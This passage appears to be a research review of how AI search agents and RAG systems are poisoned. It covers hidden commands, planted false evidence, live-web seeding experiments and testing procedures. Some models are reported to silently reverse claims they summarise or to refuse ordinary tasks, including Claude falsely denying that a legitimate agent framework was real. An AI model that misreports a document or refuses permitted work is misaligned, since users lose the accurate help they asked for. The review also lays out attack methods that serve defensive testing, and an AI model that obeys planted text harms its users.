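The closest comparison on recent models is *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models with web search 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some of the ten search results with their own pages to try to make each model recommend a chosen product or service.

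In two versions of the attack, the page looked harmless in a browser but contained hidden text that the model would read. One hid a command and the other hid false evidence written in the third person, with the same visible page and hiding places. Two other versions put the false evidence in plain view, one on a single page that looked like an institution's and the other on three pages that seemed to agree independently.

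| Model | Hidden command | Hidden false evidence | One visible page | Three visible pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% |

The averages for the hidden texts come from 2 successes with commands and 14 with false evidence, out of 572 answers each. Eight of the 14 came from Gemini 3 Flash, so the evidence that hidden false claims work better than hidden commands depends largely on one model. The visible pages give stronger evidence that many of these models accept false claims, but they do not provide a matched comparison with visible commands.

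Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training and current defences work mainly against commands, which a model can recognise and refuse, while false evidence leaves the model to draw the conclusion itself. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it by varying how the models were trained. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the tested models, also judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgements on every answer in a sample.

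Embedded instructions remain a problem even though their success rates are low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did.

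These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average at 0.5% and about 12 at 8.5%. The participants could also see the whole conversation, while someone who plants a web page usually cannot.

For false statements, the rates on recent open models are much higher when planted texts dominate the model's input. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question and passed five texts to the model. The ASR across datasets was 77% to 93% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 92% to 100% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are not directly comparable with the competition's, because this test favoured the attacker far more and counted false answers rather than harmful actions.

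SafeSearch, a test of search agents, covered five categories of risk with the same method. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that the highest attack success rate was 90.5% and that hard-to-verify misinformation was the most dangerous category.

Measured success rates for embedded instructions also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful if the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, and 1.2% when the agent also had to pass the tool the attacker's chosen details. Because of another fault, 91% of the planted commands were removed before the agent saw them but were still counted as attacks. One model had a reported rate of 62.8% but an actual rate of zero. It read the command in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

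A model that does not follow a planted instruction is not necessarily resisting it. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted instructions reached the top five results, yet two small models produced no confirmed case of obedience. Some of the instructions asked for tasks such as enciphering text, and these models answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly, so they may have tried to obey and lacked the ability. Testing with a simple command, such as adding a harmless word to the end of the reply, avoids this problem.

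### Texts that are hard to classify

"The correct answer is X" has the form of a statement, but it is about the answer to a question rather than about the world. CorruptRAG's fixed wording contains a sentence of this type. That wording worked about as well as the version in natural prose, and the detector let through nearly all the documents in both versions. A tester can treat such a sentence as a false statement unless rewriting it as a plain claim sharply lowers the attack success rate.

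If someone adds a file to a company's document store falsely stating that staff must book meeting rooms two weeks ahead, an agent that manages the calendar might cancel every booking made with less notice. The agent would be following what it takes to be company policy, as the company wants, rather than obeying a stranger's command. An instruction detector that flagged every rule would also block genuine policies.

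Chen and colleagues came close to testing this case with "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. They asked two models which skill to install in OpenClaw, an agent framework, for ten high-stakes tasks. Three planted pages recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it and supplied the exact installation command all ten times, although it had resisted almost every false product recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In a wider test on three frameworks, GPT-5.5 accepted the invented skill in 16 of 18 cases. The models wrote the command but did not run it, though an agent with permission to install software could have.

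Even with no attack, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests, and in eight it falsely denied that OpenClaw or the relevant kind of skill was legitimate. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent only had to read information, the false denials disappeared, but most answers were still unhelpful.

A planted page might falsely report that a kettle's maker has recalled it for overheating. A shop's chatbot that has orders not to help with recalled products would then stop answering questions about the kettle. The page contains no command, and the chatbot refuses because it applies the operator's own rule to the false claim. If the page also told AI systems not to discuss the kettle, an instruction detector might remove it. Leaving that instruction out would weaken the attack only slightly. As with jamming, the tester has to count refusals.

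Wang and colleagues propose an attack that combines false statements with an instruction. The attacker plants five false passages in the corpus and adds the instruction to the user's question, rather than to a document, on its way to the system, for example through a compromised browser plug-in. Whatever the user asked, the added text instructs the model to answer a different question, such as who directed *Inception*. Because the added text repeats the question the planted passages were written for, the retriever also returns those passages in the top-k. The passages then supply the false answer, "Michael Bay".

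The combined attack worked in 98% of cases on average across eight open models and three datasets, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG. But the researchers used one fixed false claim per dataset, while PoisonedRAG used a different one for each question. If those three claims were easy to accept, the combined attack would look stronger than it is. The researchers' prompt also had no protection against embedded instructions. A user who asked about something else and got the name of a film director would probably notice, though an attacker could choose a claim closer to what users usually ask about.

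**True statements that answer a different question.** Some harmful texts are neither false nor commands, so neither a fact-checker nor an instruction detector would flag them. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions so that the answer changed, then planted accurate documents that answered the rewritten versions. For the earlier question about who played Willoughby in the 1995 *Sense and Sensibility*, such a document might correctly name the actor from the 2008 television version. Across 12 pairings of models and question sets, the accuracy of search agents fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

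### Two threats or one continuum

The case for treating false statements and embedded instructions as separate threats has five steps:

1. A RAG system has to use what its documents state, because that is the purpose of retrieval.
2. It does not have to obey commands in those documents, because their authors are neither its operator nor its user.
3. A general rule against obeying documents would therefore stop embedded instructions at little cost.
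4. No equally simple rule would stop false statements, because a rule against using statements would discard the true ones too. The system has to tell them apart, which takes information from outside the text.
5. Protection against one therefore need not protect against the other, and testers should measure them separately.

The detector and warning tests directly support the last step, because both defences made embedded instructions less successful but had almost no effect on CorruptRAG.

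Critics can reply that false statements and embedded instructions form a continuum. The same sentence can inform or direct depending on how the reader takes it, and a model processes both as tokens in one sequence. The fake policy also weakens the second step. Users often want a system to follow a recipe, a repair manual or a company's rules, so refusing every command in a document would make it less useful. Xu and colleagues' published categories do not follow the division either, because they sort attacks by where they enter the system. A command planted in the corpus before retrieval therefore counts as knowledge poisoning, alongside false statements.

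The objection shows that some texts belong to both groups, but not that one defence would work for both. A command to send a file to a stranger and a false date of birth still need different remedies. The objection is stronger against the third step, because an operator has to decide which documents have the authority to direct the system. That decision depends on who can write to them, which the operator also needs to know to judge a false statement, so the two remedies are largely the same for fake policies.

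A tester can find out where a system is vulnerable without deciding whether each text counts as a false statement or an instruction. For each question, the tester writes a neutral text, a false statement, a command to give the target answer, and a text that contains both the statement and the command. All four should be the same length and sit in the same place among the passages. Testing 100 questions this way takes 400 answers. A fifth version, with a command to add a harmless word to the reply, shows whether the model follows instructions in documents even when its answer stays correct. The tester can also run borderline texts through the same test, first in their original wording and then as plain third-person prose. If the rewritten texts succeed about as often, an instruction detector is unlikely to help.

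## Testing false material that the user pastes in

When a user pastes a report, an e-mail or a news article into a conversation, the text bypasses the retriever, so the attack success rate equals the adoption rate. The pasted text is often the only one the model reads, so the model can check a false claim only against its prior knowledge.

Pasted text also tends to lose clues to its origin, such as the page address and indexing date that a RAG system can show the model. Because the text arrives in the user's message, the user seems to vouch for it, even if they pasted it because they doubted it. Several 2023 studies cited in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that models tend to agree with a view that the user asks them to confirm. Commands hidden in pasted text need the separate tests for embedded instructions.

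### When following the text is correct

A factuality error contradicts real-world facts, while a faithfulness error contradicts the material that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US medicines regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine would be both unfaithful and untrue. If the article itself had wrongly reported a rejection, a faithful summary would have to repeat the falsehood, unless it added a separate correction.

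Whether a model should repeat a false claim from pasted text depends on the wording of the request. Repeating the claim is correct when the user writes "summarise this" or "answer from this text", but it is an error when the user asks "is this true?" Many real requests don't make clear whether the answer should match the text or the facts, as when someone pastes an article and asks who runs the company.

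Sun and colleagues kept the conflict the same and changed only the task. They found which answer each of six models gave without a passage, then gave it a passage that supported that answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible passage that contradicted it. For example, the gravity of Mars is a plausible cause of the grooves on its moon Phobos, and a dance party is an implausible one.

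When the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their beliefs. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its beliefs. When the models had to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, they sometimes followed the passage instead. GPT-5.2 gave the answer that matched its beliefs 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

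The plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily say something false. Still, the results show that an instruction about which source to use influences a model's behaviour without fully controlling it.

### Corrections the user never sees

A model can also fail by correcting a text it should report, without saying so. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template of about 264 words, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise each document.

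A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. It failed if it weakened the claim, labelled it false, treated it as fiction, refused the task or reported the opposite. Every model summarised documents less faithfully when it disagreed with their claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with.

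Similar failure rates can affect users very differently. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation, one version of the open model Tulu-3 reported the opposite of what the document claimed in 46.9% of cases, without mentioning the change. Claude rarely did this (1.3%) but refused in 46.6% of cases. Users can at least see a refusal, whereas a reversed summary would hide the false claim from someone who pasted in a leaflet to find out what it tells patients.

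The problem also appeared when the models answered a question from the document instead of summarising it. Across 19 open models, the average gap was 30.6 points on the sensitive subjects, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on matters of opinion.

Models may be much more faithful to ordinary data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured facts into prose, using true, fictional and deliberately false versions. Over 32,832 outputs, false data lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, and fictional data by 0.030. With a different judge model, the fall for false data was 0.177. The effect may have been small because this task is close to copying. But the average could hide rare, serious errors, since a fall of 0.049 would also result if about one output in 80 dropped from the top score to the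 bottom.

### Invented details in clinical cases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short medical cases, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease, and doctors checked them. Six models answered every case under three conditions: normal settings, a prompt meant to reduce hallucination, and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero. This produced 5,400 outputs.

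The invented items included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. One chatbot described the invented "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes poor absorption of food and diarrhoea. Omar and colleagues counted a failure only when a model elaborated on the invented detail like this. This makes scoring clearer than in most tests of pasted text, because neither the document nor real-world facts support the explanation, so it is wrong however the user words the request.

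Models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce this rate, and shorter cases misled models slightly more often. These figures measure something different from adoption of a false date or name, because nothing a model learned in training contradicts a test that does not exist. The model has to recognize that the term is unfamiliar.

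A larger study from the same group followed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 cases written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a release from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, reports that several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

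Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models.

GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o's 10.6% can't be compared directly with its result in the 2025 test, where it elaborated on 53% of the invented details under normal settings, because the two studies used different kinds of falsehood and counted different failures.

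### Formal and informal versions

According to Dennstädt, models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of discharge notes but only 8.9% of Reddit posts, both without any added argument. The gap may not come from the clinical style, because the claims also differed. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models had probably seen refutations of them in training, whereas the researchers made up the false recommendations in the notes. Each false recommendation was also a single sentence in an otherwise genuine medical record.

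Zahraei and colleagues also asked seven models to summarise 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a direct request, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful. Most of these softened the claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those in which the model reasoned first, reversed it without saying so. The researchers attribute the milder failures to the posts' less forceful tone, but here too the informal texts made different claims from the formal ones.

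The 2026 medical study has a better-controlled comparison of framing, though not of formal and informal style. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a faulty argument attached. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 points on average, according to Dennstädt. Most of the other arguments lowered it too, perhaps because models associate such phrases with misinformation. The only two that raised it were a statement that a senior doctor had confirmed the claim and a warning that ignoring it could have serious consequences. The effect of citing a senior doctor fits the earlier results on planted documents that cite an authority.

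To isolate the effect of style, a tester can put the same false sentence in a report and in a forum post, keeping the surrounding facts the same and the length similar. Half of the documents should contain the true version instead, in case models are more sceptical of everything in a forum post.

### Two pasted documents that disagree

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages instead of altered ones. It matched 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, with 920 pairs of pages that gave opposite answers. Experts had determined the correct answers from scientific evidence. Eight models each answered 3,761 prompts, of which 81 had no document, 920 had the correct page, 920 had the incorrect page, and 1,840 had both pages, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

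| Model | No document | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

The prompts told the models to answer from the pages, so a model that followed this instruction completely would have scored close to zero with the incorrect page. The low scores in that column therefore partly measure how well the models followed instructions, not just how easily false text misled them. GPT-4o's score of 64.5% means that it often ignored the page it was told to use.

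The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the correct page than with no page. The pages averaged 2,347 words, and long, messy text may have confused such a small model. The fairest measure of the harm from the incorrect page is therefore the difference between a model's scores with the correct and incorrect pages, which was 32 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 33 for GPT-4o.

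The order in which a user pastes documents can also affect accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 13 points higher when the correct page came first, while Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, did about equally well either way.

### What a cautionary prompt changes

A short prompt that Omar and colleagues used in 2025 to reduce invention lowered the average rate at which models elaborated on invented details from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. A model that flags unfamiliar medical tests as doubtful may also flag real but rare ones, so a tester should include some of those.

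In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback outside medicine. They wrote 196 false notices asking for payments, login details or changes to arrangements such as schedules and locations, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. The table shows how often the models carried out harmful and legitimate actions, with and without a warning about misinformation.

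| Model | Harmful, no warning | Harmful, warning | Legitimate, no warning | Legitimate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and blocked 41 legitimate ones per 100 genuine notices. Suppose that one notice in 100 is false. The warning would then block about 185 legitimate actions for every harmful one it prevented:

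$$\frac{0.41 \times 99}{0.22 \times 1} \approx 185$$

That may still be worthwhile if the harmful action is a large payment, but probably not if it is a wrong calendar entry. The same calculation gives about 35 for Gemma-2-27B.

Asking the models to rate credibility acted as a kind of warning. Without that step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, and Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate rose from 29% to 48%. A tester should therefore ask a model to assess a document before the main question only if the real system does so. Even after rating false notices untrustworthy, the models still acted on 27% to 99% of them.

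Instructions to stick to the text can also make a model less faithful to it. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report the document faithfully, which raised the median faithfulness score by 8.8 points but lowered the scores of five of the 15 models tested. Before this instruction, Gemma-3 12B had often reported a false claim and added a separate disclaimer. Its faithfulness score on one group of sensitive subjects fell by 26.3 points when it was told not to add any knowledge or judgement of its own.

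### One false sentence, three requests

Suppose a user pastes in a 300-word article about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. Everything in it is true except one sentence, which names Hugh Grant as Willoughby instead of Greg Wise. The tester first checks that the model answers "Greg Wise" with no document, then gives it the article with one of three requests:

- **Summarise** the article, including the cast.
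- **Answer from the text:** according to the article, who played Willoughby?
- **Tell me what is true:** who really played Willoughby?

| Response | Summarise | Answer from the text | Tell me what is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Grant only | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Names Wise only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reports that the article names Grant, and notes separately that it was Wise | Pass | Pass | Pass |
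| Refuses to answer | Fail | Fail | Fail, counted separately |

Only the reply that reports both names passes all three. In a summary, the correction has to be clearly separate from the article's own content, or a reader might think the article contained it.

The rest of the article must not reveal the error. Grant played Edward Ferrars in the film, so a sentence mentioning that role would let the model find the mistake without knowing anything about the cast. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a test of error detection in financial documents that includes errors the text itself reveals, such as two conflicting clauses in a contract, and errors that may need outside knowledge to spot, such as a wrong legal reference. Testers should score the two kinds separately and, in long documents, vary where the false sentence appears.

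With 100 articles, three requests, and a true and a false version of each article, the test takes 600 answers, plus 100 for the run without documents. The true versions show how often the model gets the task wrong even when the article is accurate. Adding the open request, "Who played Willoughby?", takes another 200 answers and shows how the model responds when the user does not specify a standard. For that request, either a plain "Greg Wise" or a reply that reports the disagreement is a reasonable pass.

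Substring matching cannot score this test, because the best reply contains both names. A language model could judge the replies instead, but Sun and colleagues found that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdict when the facts conflict with the supplied text, so it might mark "Hugh Grant" wrong in a faithful summary. The judge's prompt should include the article, the request and the table row for each type of response.

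## Testing on the live web

In a live test, the tester publishes an invented claim on the open web and then asks commercial assistants about it. This tests every step from a search engine's discovery of the page to the wording of the answer. However, the tester sees only the answer and its links, and controls almost nothing between publishing the claim and receiving the answer. In a laboratory test, the tester decides what the model reads, or at least which corpus it searches.

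### What the tester cannot see or control

Nobody outside the company that runs an assistant knows how it ranks pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined 90 days of answers from AI search engines. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, and those searches returned pages in a different order from Google's or Bing's. A tester therefore can't use a page's position on Google to estimate whether ChatGPT will find it. Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, also differ from its ordinary ranking. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that 29.8% of the sites cited in these summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search (WashU, 2026).

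The assistant also decides whether to search at all. In the same study of 55,393 Google searches, an AI Overview appeared for 13.7%, including nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. If a tester types keywords and no AI Overview appears, the test does not show whether Google's AI would have repeated the false claim. Such searches need their own column in the results.

The web changes during the test because other people publish pages and search engines update their indexes without notice. The company that runs the model may also replace it before the test ends.

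Finally, the same question can get different answers on different runs. If an assistant repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers, a test with five independent answers would miss the problem 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), while a test with 30 would miss it about 4% of the time. But answers collected in one afternoon are not independent, because if the search engine has not yet indexed the planted page, none of them can draw on it. It's better to spread the questions over many days.

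### A responsible procedure

Researchers disagree about whether to run live tests. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, refused to plant false text on the live web, which they consider ethically unacceptable because it pollutes public information. They instead intercepted search results on their way to the model and added the false text to them. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did publish invented claims, under strict limits on subject matter. They argue that companies already sell this kind of placement and that defenders need the measurements.

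Interception is better whenever the tester controls the system, because it allows tests on any subject and leaves nothing to clean up. A live test is justified only if the tester needs to know how a closed commercial service behaves. The following procedure is based on Liu and colleagues' work, with some additions.

1. **Invent something harmless.** The claim should do no damage if a stranger believes it. An imaginary knitting pattern would do. Liu and colleagues ruled out health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people, and did not impersonate anyone.
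2. **Add traceable details.** An odd number or a made-up name shows that an answer came from the tester's page. If the page states that the pattern repeats every 37 stitches, an answer with that number is unlikely to be a coincidence.
3. **Ask before publishing.** The tester puts every question to every assistant and searches the web for the invented name. Liu and colleagues required the share of assistants with a substantive answer to be below 0.05. With ten assistants, that means none.
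4. **Invent a second subject and never publish it.** Assistants sometimes make up answers about things that don't exist, and this control shows how often.
5. **Publish on a site the tester controls,** under the tester's own name and within the site's rules, and log the time and address.
6. **Ask the same questions every day.** Each goes into a new conversation with memory switched off. The log records the date, time, product, model name if shown, country, whether the assistant searched, the full answer and the links.
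7. **Stop on a date fixed in advance.** The tester deletes the page or replaces it with a notice that the claim was invented, then keeps asking until the claim has disappeared from the answers.

The score should record separately whether the assistant links to the page, repeats a traceable detail from it, and presents the claim as true. An assistant that links to the page and writes "one website describes this pattern, but nothing else confirms it" does the first two but not the third.

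If an assistant never mentions the planted claim, the tester can paste the page's text into a conversation and ask again. If the assistant then accepts the claim, it probably failed to find the page the first time. If it questions the claim, it may have found the page and rejected it. The test is imperfect because assistants treat pasted text differently from search results.

### The hot-dog championship

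BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran the best-known live test. In February 2026, he reported that he had published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that never took place. The other people listed were either invented or real reporters who had agreed to appear.

Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews copied the text almost word for word from his page. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude had discounted the page or had not picked it up yet, which the pasting step above would have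 helped to settle.

A second page, about imaginary traffic officers who were good at Hula-Hooping, also worked. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the recording, an AI Overview named two of the officers. Lily Ray, the search specialist who had tipped Germain off, ran her own test in January 2026 by publishing an article about a Google update that never happened. The article said Google had approved the update between slices of leftover pizza. Ray wrote in Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours.

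These tests show that one page on a personal site can be enough to change an assistant's answer. The success rate is unknown, because the published accounts do not report how many times anyone asked or how many other attempts failed. The subject also had almost no competing pages, which makes it a data void. At least one imitation failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own article claiming a later victory, but the assistant she asked still named Germain. Germain suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article called it false.

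Publicity then reversed the result. When Gizmodo asked, AI Overviews answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions and then, when pressed for real data, mentioned Germain's claim and dismissed it. By then, articles explaining the hoax were online. Writing about an experiment before it ends therefore changes the web content on which later tests are run.

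*How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a researcher's invented deodorant brand over real products. This is closer to the commercial case than the hot dog example, and more worrying because real deodorants have plenty of pages about them. But Marketplace mentions the test only as the starting point for an interview and gives no figures on how often the recommendation appeared.

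### A made-up protocol on ten assistants

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University ran the most systematic live test. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded which sites each tool cited. For each tool, they then picked the most-cited site where they could publish, which gave nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu.

In April 2026 they posted three articles on each site, one about a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", one about a fictional keyboard, and one about the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They asked each tool five questions about each subject every day for a week. All ten tools except DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen cited the posts about the protocol.

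The published rates count answers only from the day a tool first cited the posts onward. The last column of the table shows citations as a share of all 35 answers scheduled for the week, counting any missing answers as failures.

| Tool | Cited the posts, from first citation | Repeated a planted detail, from first citation | Cited the posts, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 86% |
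| Doubao (ByteDance) | 30 of 35 | 23 of 35 | 86% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 46% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 43% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 37% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 14% |

The choice of starting day matters most for Yuanbao, whose published citation rate of 100% rests on five answers, all apparently from the last day of the week. The whole-week figure doesn't separate slow indexing from a low tendency to cite. The published rate is useful for judging what happens once a tool has found a page, and the whole-week figure for judging a user's risk during the first week.

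Citing a page is also much more common than repeating its details. Perplexity linked to the posts in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a planted detail, although with so few answers the true rate of repetition could still be as high as about 10%. Liu and colleagues recorded whether a detail appeared, not whether the answer presented it as true, so their figures are not comparable with the attack success rates in earlier sections.

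The posts on the other two subjects did much worse. Only three of the ten tools cited those about the programming debate, and only three cited those about the keyboard. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week* points out that, among the four tools that mainly draw on English pages, only Perplexity cited the programming posts, in 11% of its answers, and none cited the keyboard posts. After the first citation, planted details appeared in 3.5% of answers about the programming debate and 4.7% of those about the keyboard, compared with 32.2% for the protocol.

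The researchers note that they can't single out a cause, because subject, competition and type of question all changed together. The explanation that only subjects with no other coverage are vulnerable doesn't fit the keyboard well, because it was also fictional, though questions about which keyboard to buy bring up many real ones.

A follow-up makes the failures look less general. Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, all everyday things such as products, food and places, and published only three posts on each. Nine of the ten produced at least one citation or planted detail, and the typical subject reached about half of the tools. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the posts and 28.8% contained a planted detail. The study did not test false claims about real products.

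### Where the page stands and how long it lasts

The choice of site made a large difference. For five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues placed one article on a site that the tools often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the first citation or planted detail came from the often-cited site. The other sites needed at least 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week.

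That seems to contradict Germain's success with a personal website. His site may have had an established reputation with search engines, unlike a site set up for an experiment, or his question may have matched no other page. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a tester who publishes only on a new site and sees no effect has learned little about the assistant.

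Time to first citation ranged from 24 hours to more than five days in the Fudan test, so a one-day test would have missed several tools. The researchers deleted all their posts after the eleventh day and kept questioning the tools for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the protocol on the last day, and some other tools occasionally cited deleted posts. The researchers suggest that the tools were using stored copies or out-of-date indexes.

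*Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, on the French site Developpez, describes a much longer test reported on LinkedIn. The person who ran it claims to have generated more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics for about $50 in March 2026. Google reportedly dropped nearly all of them from its index within a month, while ChatGPT and other models continued to cite them for seven months. Nobody appears to have independently verified these claims. If they are accurate, such tests also carry a risk, because banks, large companies and academic work linked to the pages, and the person who ran the test can't withdraw those references.

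Liu and colleagues bought a $14 package from a company that promises visibility in AI answers. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts about a fictional imaging technique. Within another hour, the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often this works. The researchers did not control the accounts, so they could only ask for the posts to be deleted.

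### One comment on a popular page

An attacker who can't get a new page noticed may be able to add text to an existing one. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this attack on deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a report with citations. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a good restaurant, through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

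Pages that users can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved. The same pages kept coming up for different questions, including one YouTube video that appeared for 11 questions in the same topic. An attacker therefore only needs to find a page that appears for most questions on a subject and add a comment there, without having to guess the agent's searches.

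The researchers simulated this by adding about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the extract that a search engine shows with each result. These extracts are typically about 25 words long, so the planted words made up roughly a third of the resulting text. With one altered page, the agents received the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs. In those runs, the final report named the invented business 38% to 51% of the time.

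The paper's abstract presents 38% to 51% as a share of all reports, but the results section makes clear that it covers only the runs in which the agent received the text. For Co-STORM the overall rate is

$$0.606 \times 0.506 \approx 0.307$$

so about 31% of all its reports mentioned the invented business. This is the product of retrieval and adoption again, and it is exact here because no report named the business unless the agent had received the planted text.

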